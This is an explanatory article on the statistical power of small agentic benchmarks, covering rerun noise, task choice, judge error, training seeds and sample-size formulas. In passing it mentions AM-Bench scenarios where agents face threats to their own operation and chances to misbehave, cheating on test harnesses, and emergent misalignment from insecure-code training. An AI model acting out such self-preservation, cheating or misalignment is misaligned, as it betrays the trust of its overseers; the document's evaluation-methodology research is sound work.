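# Statistical power of small agentic task suites for detecting intervention effects

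## Testing an intervention on a small set of tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or an email account. Developers and safety researchers often change their agents by rewriting a prompt, adding a tool or a safeguard, or training the model further. To find out whether such a change (an intervention) has an effect, they usually run the agent with and without it on a fixed set of tasks and compare the scores. Statistical power is the probability that such a comparison detects an effect when there is one.

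If an agent passes 25 of 50 tasks before a change to its prompt and 28 after, its score rises from 50% to 56%, a gain of 6 percentage points. How much evidence this gain provides about the new prompt depends on how much the two scores could differ by chance.

### What a task suite is, and why most are small

The 50 tasks make up a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that each come with an environment for the agent to act in and a rule for scoring the result. A typical example is Terminal-Bench, a suite for agents that work from a command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts in each of its tasks: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer system with the necessary files), a set of tests run by a program at the end, and a reference solution that proves the task can be done. An agent's complete attempt at a task is a rollout. A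 rerun is another attempt by the same agent at the same task, which may well end differently because language models choose their words partly at random. The agent with the old prompt and the agent with the new one are the two arms of the comparison.

Scoring is mostly based on what the agent leaves behind. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the agent's finished files into a second container and run the tests there, which prevents many ways of cheating. Each rollout passes or fails. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a suite of long desktop workflows from XLANG Lab and collaborators, adds partial credit, with about 27 checkpoints per task. The two measures can differ widely. When the suite was released in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit.

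A simple program cannot grade some outcomes, so a second language model grades them. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated office, where it encounters a threat to its own operation or goals and an opportunity to act improperly. A language model then uses a rubric to judge whether the agent took the opportunity. Any scoring rule can be wrong. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an agent that did nothing and still passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service suite. Power calculations assume that the scoring rule is sound, and adding tasks does not correct a faulty one.

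Question-and-answer tests for language models can be very large; MATH has 5,000 mathematics problems. Agentic suites are far smaller, partly because rollouts are expensive. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the average cost per task ranged from about $2.40 to $76, depending on the model. At the top rate, running 50 tasks once in both arms would cost about $7,600. A Hugging Face article estimates that PaperBench, in which an agent replicates machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 for one pass through 20 papers. The same article puts the cost of running nine agentic benchmarks with nine models at $40,000 for one attempt per task and roughly $320,000 for eight.

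But rollouts are not always expensive. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard lists full evaluations costing from about $100 to $9,600. A researcher with a cheap model could afford to run many more tasks than the suite contains, but someone would have to write them first. *OSWorld 2.0* hosted 31 imitation web services, and two people besides its author worked through each task from start to finish. The median task takes a skilled user 1.6 hours. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a workplace benchmark, took experts roughly 110 hours to build, including tasks, environments and graders, which came to about $13,000 at $120 an hour. The agents then finished all 192 runs in about 53 hours of running time.

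Researchers with enough money and expert help can build a larger suite. *APEX-Agents* (2026) recruited 256 bankers, consultants, lawyers and other professionals, with 12.9 years' experience on average, for its suite of about 480 tasks. Even so, when new experts worked through a fifth of the tasks, one in ten of those had a minor fault. Automation makes tasks less expensive to build, but the expense can still limit a suite's size. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) used a language model to construct its tasks, at $35 to $40 and one to two hours each, and stopped at 40 because of the time and cost of building and running more.

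Suites also shrink with age. Terminal-Bench had 80 tasks in May 2025, 89 that November, 74 in a new set in July 2026 and 66 a month later. In the last reduction, its maintainers removed two tasks that every current model family solved every time, two that models refused to attempt, two whose solutions had become public and two with unresolved faults.

The table gives the sizes of these suites and of several others. The April 2026 counts come from Hugging Face.

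| Suite | What the agent does | Tasks | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX-Agents* | Professional work in banking, consulting and law | about 480 | January 2026 |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Long workflows on a desktop computer | 108 | June 2026 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 75 | April 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and systems work in a terminal | 66 | August 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs to open-source software | 50 | April 2026 |
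| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduction of published results | 45 | April 2026 |
| *STAGE-Claw* | Personal-assistant tasks | 40 | June 2026 |
| PaperBench | Replication of machine-learning papers | 20 | April 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research engineering | 7 | April 2026 |
| AM-Bench (safety) | Office work with an opening for misconduct | 35 | October 2026 |

AM-Bench has 35 scenarios, which is large for its subject. The 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues that it builds on had three. Zhang and colleagues collect 25 responses to each AM-Bench scenario, giving 875 rollouts per model but still only 35 different situations. Pooling safety suites to get a larger one is hard because their builders worked separately. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 suites and found inconsistent threat models and incompatible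 measures. They ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the four ranked the models alike.

### What the 6-point gain shows

An agent's success probability on a task is the share of its rollouts that would succeed if it attempted the task indefinitely. The true effect of the new prompt is the change it makes to the average of these probabilities across the tasks. The 6 points are an estimate of this effect, which cannot be observed directly. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true effect, due to chance.

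For a pass rate p on n unrelated tasks, with one rollout each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives √(0.50 × 0.50/50), or 7.1 points, for the old prompt and 7.0 points for the new one. If the two arms are independent, their errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the standard error of the gain is √(7.1² + 7.0²), or about 10 points. The estimate is smaller than its own standard error. (Both arms in fact faced the same 50 tasks, and an analysis that compares them task by task can usually do better than 10 points.)

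A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 26, so the result is compatible with the prompt doing serious damage or working very well.

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Chance would produce a gap of at least three tasks, in either direction, more than half the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this probability is below 5%, a threshold known as the significance level. With a standard error of 10 points, a gain has to reach about 20 points to be significant, so the agent would have had to pass 35 tasks with its new prompt.

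The test gives a false positive when the result is significant but the prompt does nothing, and the significance level holds the rate of these errors at 5%. A false negative is a non-significant result for a prompt that does have an effect, and its rate depends on the size of that effect. If the new prompt truly adds 6 points, estimates from repeated experiments would scatter around 6 with a standard error of 10, and only about 9% of them would be far enough from zero to be significant. The comparison therefore has about 9% power and a false negative rate of about 91%. A team that tested eleven equally good prompts could expect to detect an effect for about one of them.

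The same calculation also gives the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, conventionally 80%. For 80% of estimates to exceed the 20-point threshold, the true effect must be about 8 points above it, so the MDE is roughly 28 points. The new prompt would have to raise the agent's success rate from 50% to nearly 80% for this experiment to detect the improvement reliably.

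Psychologists were calculating the power of their experiments by the 1960s, but researchers on language models took it up much later. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) argued that their field had largely ignored power, and offered a general way to calculate it by simulation. The researcher assumes an effect and a degree of variability, generates thousands of artificial datasets from them, and runs the planned test on each one. Power is the share of these tests that give a significant result in the right direction. In the paper's opening example, 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. The test detects this preference more than 80% of the time with a sample of 100 people, but only about 30% of the time with 25.

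Card and colleagues then compared the minimum detectable effect (MDE) of each test in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests at the time, with the gains that published papers had claimed on it. The smallest test, WNLI, had 147 examples and an MDE of 5.3 points, while the average claimed gain was 1.7 points. The MDE also exceeded the average claimed gain on two tests with around 1,800 examples each. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so they inferred from other data how often the competing models agreed, and the individual figures are approximate. They advised researchers to calculate power before an evaluation and to enlarge or retire tests that had become too small. WNLI has more than twice as many items as Terminal-Bench 4.0. Effects were also easier to detect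 on WNLI because the best models were right on over 90% of its examples, and scores near the ceiling vary less than scores near 50%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the argument to current language models and gave formulas for the standard errors above and for the number of questions needed for a comparison.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

Miller assumes that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions, and aims to learn about that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the paper, calls it a "question universe" and holds that the average over the whole universe matters more than the observed average. Not everyone who compares two agents has this aim. "Did the new prompt help?" can ask whether it helped on the tasks tested or whether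 it would help across the population they represent.

We can ask whether the new prompt raised the agent's chances of success on these 50 tasks, or whether it would help on other tasks of the same kind. For the first question, the tasks are fixed and only the rollouts vary by chance. For the second, the choice of tasks is also a source of chance, since a different 50 might have suited the new prompt better or worse.

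Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports a comparison of two configurations of a coding agent on five fixed tasks. One led the other by 0.054 in average score, largely because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. In three fresh runs of each configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task vanished. Jarmak states that the conclusion "covers these five fixed tasks and no wider population". Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, holds the outcomes fixed as well as the tasks, to find how much of a finished benchmark would have been enough to reach the same verdict. Huang notes that claims about future tasks need a different model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement, but this figure accounts only for variation between runs, as do the margins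 of about 3 points on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

A developer whose agent does the same few dozen jobs every night may only need to know whether an intervention works on those jobs. A researcher who writes that a safeguard makes agents behave better is nearly always making a claim about other tasks of the same kind, but hardly anyone draws the test tasks at random from a larger set. Zhang and colleagues wrote one scenario for each pairing of seven industries with five kinds of threat. Most tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* came from trained annotators, who took ideas from Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own working days. "Tasks of the same kind" therefore means tasks that these people might equally well have written. No standard error measures how closely those tasks resemble the work an agent meets in use.

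## What varies between tasks, reruns and trained models

The standard error of 7.1 points for an agent that passes 25 of 50 tasks comes from both the agent's inconsistency between runs and the choice of tasks. Reruns reduce the error from inconsistency, but only new tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks, so a researcher with a limited budget needs to know how large each source of error is. An intervention that retrains the model also adds randomness from training, which neither reruns nor new tasks remove.

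### Splitting the variance

Score each rollout 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and take a task on which the agent's success probability is p. Its outcomes on that task average p. A pass lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p, and a failure lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance from the average:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

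This within-task variance peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 at a success probability of 10% or 90% and to about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A task that the agent always passes or always fails adds nothing to the variation between reruns.

Across a suite, the distance from a single outcome to the overall average p̄ has two parts: the distance from the outcome to its own task's success probability pᵢ, and the distance from pᵢ to p̄. Squaring their sum also produces a cross term, but this averages to zero because the outcomes on each task average exactly pᵢ. What remains is the law of total variance:

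total variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the suite's within-task variance, and the average of (pᵢ − p̄)² is its between-task variance. For pass/fail outcomes, they add up to p̄(1 − p̄), which appears in the formula for the standard error.

In a suite of 50 unrelated tasks with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 (the 50-task example from here on), the total variance of a single task outcome is 0.25, of which 0.167 is within tasks and 0.083 is between them. Dividing by 50 and taking square roots gives standard deviations in the pass rate of 5.8 percentage points from reruns of the same tasks, 4.1 from the choice of tasks, and 7.1 from both combined.

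At least two runs are needed to separate the variance between tasks from the variance within them. An agent that always passes 25 of 50 tasks and always fails the other 25 has a total variance of 0.25, all of it between tasks. The total is the same for an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task, but all of it is within tasks. Both agents would pass about 25 tasks in a single run.

With K rollouts per task, a researcher can estimate both the within-task and between-task variance from p̂, the share of rollouts that passed on each task. The within-task variance is the average of p̂(1 − p̂), multiplied by K/(K − 1) to correct for the underestimate from a small sample. The variance of p̂ across tasks overstates the between-task variance because each p̂ includes some rerun noise, so the researcher subtracts the within-task variance divided by K. With two rollouts per task, the within-task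 variance is half the share of tasks on which the two rollouts disagree.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, published enough detail to try this on real data. They ran one coding agent five times on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 tasks. Automatic checks gave these results:

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
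| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half the tasks (16 of 32) passed in some runs and failed in others. A task that passed two of its five runs has an estimated variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/4 = 0.30, and the average over all 32 tasks is 0.128. The observed pass rates have a variance of 0.097 across tasks, but this includes about 0.128/5 from within-task variation. Subtracting that leaves 0.071 between tasks, so nearly two-thirds of the total variance is within tasks. Within-task variance alone gives the suite's pass rate on a single run a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

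Podivilov and colleagues nonetheless describe their small benchmark as stable, because its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points over the five runs. The index averages the pass rate with five scores from a language model, so a change in the pass rate moves the index by a sixth as much.

The correction for small K matters a great deal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with 1,000 answers per question as a reference. With five answers per question and no correction, the estimated between-question variance of a comparison was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Wang also warns against estimating rerun noise from overall scores alone. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate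 from the results on each question.

### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* is based on 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported bug in open-source software. The rollouts cover twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps) and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination. Across the ten identically configured runs, the highest and lowest pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

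Scores vary more on smaller suites. On 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be √10 times as large, or about 4.7 points, and the scores from ten identical runs would typically span about 15 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation across runs for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and for some it rose. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Runs can still differ because the software that serves the model processes requests in batches and splits the arithmetic across chips, and tiny rounding differences can change which token is most probable. Temperature 0 can also change how well the agent performs, as when one model's average pass rate dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%.

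Small differences grow because an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. For one model, the median first difference between two rollouts came at the fifth token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 rollouts, on a task to change how the web framework Django divides results into pages, the first 93 tokens were identical before one rollout continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then looked in a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

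Short tasks leave less room for such divergence. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found little rerun noise in tests, mostly at temperature 0, where models only had to produce correct function calls in a single turn. Rewording the prompt changed the results more than rerunning it did.

The environment can also cause identical agents to get different results. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tested a system that gives a coding agent feedback after its first attempt at a web-development task fails. The arms with and without feedback used the same model at temperature 0, so their first attempts should have matched, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) the first attempt passed in one arm and failed in the other. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to servers that started at different speeds, commands that timed out and files that appeared in a different order.

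However, the two arms were not quite identical. The tasks come in chains of 20, and an agent that fails a task twice never reaches the rest of the chain. Feedback that turns an early failure into a pass therefore gives the agent first attempts at later tasks it would otherwise have missed. Results also varied widely on the projects where the researchers switched feedback off, which do not have this problem. The share of tasks passed within two attempts fell from 50% to 0% on one project and from 30% to 0% on another. Because one early failure can keep the agent from reaching 17 later tasks, the suite's 1,000 tasks provide far less information than 1,000 independent tasks would.

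In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task, in which an agent had to improve the code that trains a model to predict flight delays. The score was the probability that the resulting model ranks a late flight above one that left on time, so it could take any value between 0 and 1. The within-task variance of a graded score like this is the variance of the scores across reruns, not p(1 − p). They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine.

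Among runs that obeyed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparing two agents on the same model by the average of three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. The variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote, since retraining from the same delivered code reproduced its score to within about 0.0002. All 312 runs were of one task, so they don't show how the agents would compare on others.

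### Which part dominates a comparison

When a researcher compares two arms task by task, as in a paired comparison, the between-task part measures how much the intervention's effect varies from task to task. Tasks that are hard for both arms no longer add to it. The within-task part now includes the inconsistency of both arms.

In the 50-task example, suppose the two arms' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, so that largely the same tasks are hard for both. The variance of the effect between tasks is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.083, or 0.017. The within-task variance is 2 × 0.167, or 0.333, which is 20 times as large. Nearly all the noise in a single run of this comparison comes from agents getting different results on the same task from one run to the next, and reruns can average it out.

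Across more than 100,000 pairs of real models and many tests, Wang found that rerun noise also typically exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half that from rerun noise. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large. The 50-task example lies between these, at less than a quarter. Wang attributes this pattern to today's models learning from similar data by similar methods, so that models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

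Which kind of noise is larger depends on the setting. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, within-question noise was larger at temperature 0.8, and between-question noise was larger at 0.2. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so measures of harmful behaviour may follow a different pattern.

How much an effect varies between tasks also depends on the intervention. Suppose a new browser tool makes 10 of 50 tasks go from always failing to always succeeding and does nothing for the other 40. The average gain is 20 points, and the variance of the effect across tasks is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. When the gain is generalized to other tasks of the same kind, its standard error is √(0.16/50), or 5.7 points, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce it. The effect varies much less between tasks when a change shifts every task a little, such as a slightly better model.

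For this reason Wang calls the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper incorrect: they include only the noise between reruns.

### Differences between arms that reruns preserve

Reruns average out random variation between rollouts. But if every rollout in one arm has more memory than those in the other, the measured effect includes the effect of the extra memory, and further reruns make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

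Such differences can be as large as the effects under study. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, significant at the 1% level. In the 50-task example, 100 rollouts per task in each arm would reduce the standard error from reruns to 0.8 points. If one arm scored 6 points higher only because its machines had more memory, the gap would be more than seven standard errors from zero and would look like very strong evidence for that arm's intervention.

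*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) helps explain how this happens. Lifting the time and memory limits on the same suite raised pass rates by 5 to 10 points, mostly because a handful of tasks that kept timing out under the limits succeeded reliably without them. Slow responses from the model's provider used up the allowed time, as did software downloads, which took longer when several rollouts shared one network connection. An arm that runs alone overnight may therefore score higher than one that runs alongside other experiments.

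An intervention can itself slow the agent down. For example, a safeguard that checks each action before the agent takes it may push some rollouts past a tight time limit. The resulting failures are a real effect of the safeguard, but they might not occur with a longer limit, so the result applies only to the limit used in the experiment.

Crashed rollouts raise a similar problem. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded about 27% of Terminal-Bench trials from an analysis of agents' failures because of errors such as sandbox crashes and provider interruptions. It kept agent timeouts, 11.8% of which passed because of work the agent had done before time ran out. Excluding crashes is harmless when they affect both arms equally. But if long rollouts crash more often and the intervention makes rollouts longer, the exclusions remove more of the difficult cases from the intervention arm than from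 the control arm.

How a model is served can also affect its score. In *AgentLens*, the same model with the same scaffold had a quality index of 67.3 on the company's own machines and 60.6 through an outside provider. Podivilov and colleagues attribute another model's last-place finish largely to a fault in how the provider handled its tool calls.

Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger model with runs of a smaller one from the day before, so such a change could have explained the gain they measured. They found no drift between the first and second halves of the larger model's runs, and an earlier experiment, in which runs of the two models overlapped in time, had given a gain of similar size. They concluded that a provider change was unlikely to explain the gain, but could not exclude it.

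One rollout can affect the next if they share a container. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), a test of prompts that assign an agent a scientific profession, the cloud service sometimes reused a container and cleared only its working directory, so a later rollout could start with packages already installed and spend less time on setup. Nobody had logged which rollouts shared a container, so the researchers could not measure the effect. They recommend a fresh container for every run.

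Finally, the suite itself can change between arms. In *Benchmarks as Software* (a different paper from the crash analysis above, which has the same main title), Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. A team that tested its baseline on the old version and its intervention on the new one could mistake the repairs for an improvement in the agent.

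### Errors in judging

A judge's random mistakes add to the within-task variance and shrink the measured effect. Reruns can average out the added variance but don't correct the shrinkage. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of passing rollouts and 10% of failing ones, a true effect of 6 points will appear as 4.8 on average, because the mistakes pull the measured pass rates in both arms towards 50%.

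Judges also differ systematically from one another, and rerunning the same judge does not reveal these differences. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of harmful side effects of training, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how well models' responses matched human values. Haiku gave 94% of responses the same score on a second pass, but it agreed only moderately with another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

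Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed three judges' ratings of 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Adding more responses does not reduce the error from the choice of judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

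Those figures describe the error in a single score. In a comparison, a judge that is equally strict with both arms does little harm, because its strictness largely cancels out, but a judge that treats the arms differently can bias the result. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same work by agents built on those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons each favoured the agent from its own model family, and in 5% each favoured the other's. Both still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent overall. A prompt that merely made an agent write more like its judge could raise the agent's score in the same way.

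The researcher should therefore use the same judge to score both arms, with the arm labels hidden, and repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Judges can agree and still be wrong, so the researcher also needs a sample of human verdicts.

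### Interleaving the arms and testing the baseline against itself

Interleaving the arms is the main protection against differences in time and equipment. The researcher runs each task with and without the intervention at about the same time, in random order and on the same kind of machine. A slow evening or an unannounced model update then affects both arms to a similar degree. This turns what would have been a constant bias into random noise, which reruns reduce and the standard error can reflect.

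Tasks also need enough computing resources that time and memory limits don't determine the result. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time and memory than necessary, then chose limits that left the scores unchanged. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

A baseline-against-baseline test checks whether these precautions have worked. The researcher runs the unchanged agent in both arms, then scores and analyzes the results as in a real comparison. Any difference is due to chance or to a fault in the procedure. Over many such tests, about 5% should be significant at the 5% level, and a much higher rate means the standard errors are too small or the arms are not equivalent. If the real experiment will run its arms on different days or machines, a test that doesn't will miss the resulting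 bias.

WatchPoint gave no feedback on some kinds of project, so its two arms were identical there. Their pass rates on those projects after two attempts still differed by 3.2 points, more than the 2.7-point gain on the projects with feedback. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that chance alone can produce differences of 6 points in the overall result.

*AgentLens* had a judge compare two sets of work by the same model. The judge favoured one set by 0.20 on the quality of the end result, more than half of its 0.37 preference for a strong model over a much weaker one. The two sets were within 0.03 of each other on the other four measures, so a researcher who looked only at the end result would have seen an improvement that did not exist.

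A baseline-against-baseline test cannot detect problems that only the intervention causes, such as extra timeouts from a slow safeguard. It also slightly understates the noise of a real comparison, because it leaves out how much the intervention's effect varies between tasks. In the 50-task example, the standard error is 8.2 points for the baseline against itself and 8.4 points for the real comparison.

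### Training seeds

Some interventions retrain the model, for example by fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. A number called the training seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, so the same procedure with another seed produces a different model. A claim that a training procedure makes agents safer is about all the models the procedure might produce. One training run is a sample of one from those models, however many rollouts the researcher collects from it.

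Treating the rollouts as independent evidence about the procedure hides this variation. Rerun noise is independent across tasks, so it tends to average out over a suite. But Wang points out that an unlucky training seed can lower a model's chances on many tasks at once.

To measure the effect of seeds, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and recorded how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. For five draws from a normal distribution, a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. This estimate is probably high, since it comes from the widest case and includes some randomness from generating the responses. Fine-tuning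 made the models substantially more harmful than before in every combination, so seeds did not obscure an effect of that size.

Smaller effects are more vulnerable to variation between training seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. Every trained model completed 240 sentences three times, and a judge scored the 720 responses from 0 to 10. Two of the 12 models showed significant misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, insecure code lowered the score by 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and by 2.06 with the other (highly significant), so a study with only one seed could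 have reported either result.

Two seeds are too few to estimate how much such effects vary. Counting how many effects reach significance is also crude, since two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The average effect and its spread over more seeds would be more informative.

The spread between seeds limits what a comparison can detect. Suppose the scores of models trained by the same procedure have a standard deviation of 4 points, and a team trains three models per arm and runs each often enough to eliminate rollout noise. The standard error of the difference between the arms is 4 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 3.3 points. With only six models from which to estimate the spread, a t-test requires a difference of 2.78 standard errors for significance instead of 1.96, or about 9 points. For 80% power, the true effect must be about 3 points larger still, so the MDE is about 12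 points, however many rollouts the team runs. The usual formula of 2.8 standard errors gives only 9 points because it assumes that the team knows the spread between seeds. Training five models per arm would lower the MDE to about 8 points, and ten would lower it to about 5.

With one model per arm, the team cannot estimate the spread between seeds. If its rollouts measure the difference between the two models with a standard error of 1 point, a test based on those rollouts would be significant in about 73% of comparisons between two identical training procedures. The two models would in fact differ in those comparisons, but it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the procedure.

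Wang compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Averaging removed much of the rollout noise and raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. But checkpoints from the same training run share its seed, so testing several of them does not show how much results vary between runs with different seeds.

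Seeds sometimes matter less than this. Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On nq, a question-answering test, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, while on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fewer did. A team has to run its baseline training procedure several times to find out which pattern its own suite follows. If the baseline is a finished model that the team does not retrain, only the intervention arm varies by seed. The comparison then measures the full effect of further training, including any changes that harmless data would also have caused. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models on secure code to separate out those changes.

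A team with a fixed budget soon gains more from another training run than from further rollouts. In the 50-task example, with ten rollouts per task, one model's pass rate on those tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. Including a spread of 4 points between seeds raises the total error for one model to 4.4 points, and unlimited further rollouts would lower it only to 4.0.

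## How many tasks and reruns a comparison needs

The number of tasks a comparison needs, and the number of reruns per task, depend on the size of the effect the team wants to detect, how inconsistent the agent is from run to run, and how much the intervention's effect differs between tasks. Miller gives a formula that combines these three factors.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose both arms attempt the same n unrelated tasks. Arm A, with the intervention, makes K_A rollouts of each task, and arm B, without it, makes K_B. The researcher subtracts B's pass rate from A's on each task.

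These differences vary across tasks because the intervention's true effect varies, with variance ω², and because each pass rate contains rerun noise. A single rollout in arm A has an average within-task variance of σ_A², and averaging K_A rollouts divides this by K_A. Arm B contributes σ_B²/K_B in the same way. The rollouts are independent, so the variances add:

variance of one task's difference = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

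The estimated effect is the average of n such differences, so its standard error is the square root of this variance divided by n. A significant estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The MDE, δ, is therefore 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

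n = (z_sig + z_power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

z_sig is 1.96 and z_power is 0.84. For 90% power, z_power rises to 1.28 and the team needs 34% more tasks. Running many tests requires a stricter significance level, which raises z_sig. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many tasks. The formula leaves out differences between training seeds, so it understates the error when the intervention retrains the model.

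When the success probabilities in both arms have variance v and correlation r, ω² equals 2(1 − r)v. Miller's illustration uses probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, with variance 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5, so ω² is 1/12. The paper's value of 1/9 is an arithmetic error. With no rerun noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 727 questions, not the paper's 969. The same error affects a second example, in which increasing the answers per question from one to ten on a 198-question test lowers the MDE from 12.9 points to 6.8, not from the paper's 13.2 to 7.5.

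The formula is correct. Miller concludes from the figure of 969 that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, but for agents, the assumption that there is no rerun noise matters more. With the same spread of probabilities and one rollout per task in each arm, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,600 tasks.

### What 50 tasks can detect

In the 50-task example, ω² is 1/60 and the within-task variance is 1/6 in each arm. With one rollout per task and arm, the standard error is √((1/60 + 1/6 + 1/6)/50), or 8.4 points. The MDE is 2.8 times as large, about 23 points. Five rollouts per task lower the MDE to 11 points, and ten lower it to 9. Even unlimited reruns would only lower it to 5, because reruns don't reduce ω².

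The table gives the MDE in percentage points for suites of other sizes with the same variances.

| Tasks | 1 rollout per task and arm | 5 rollouts | 10 rollouts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.1 | 18.1 | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

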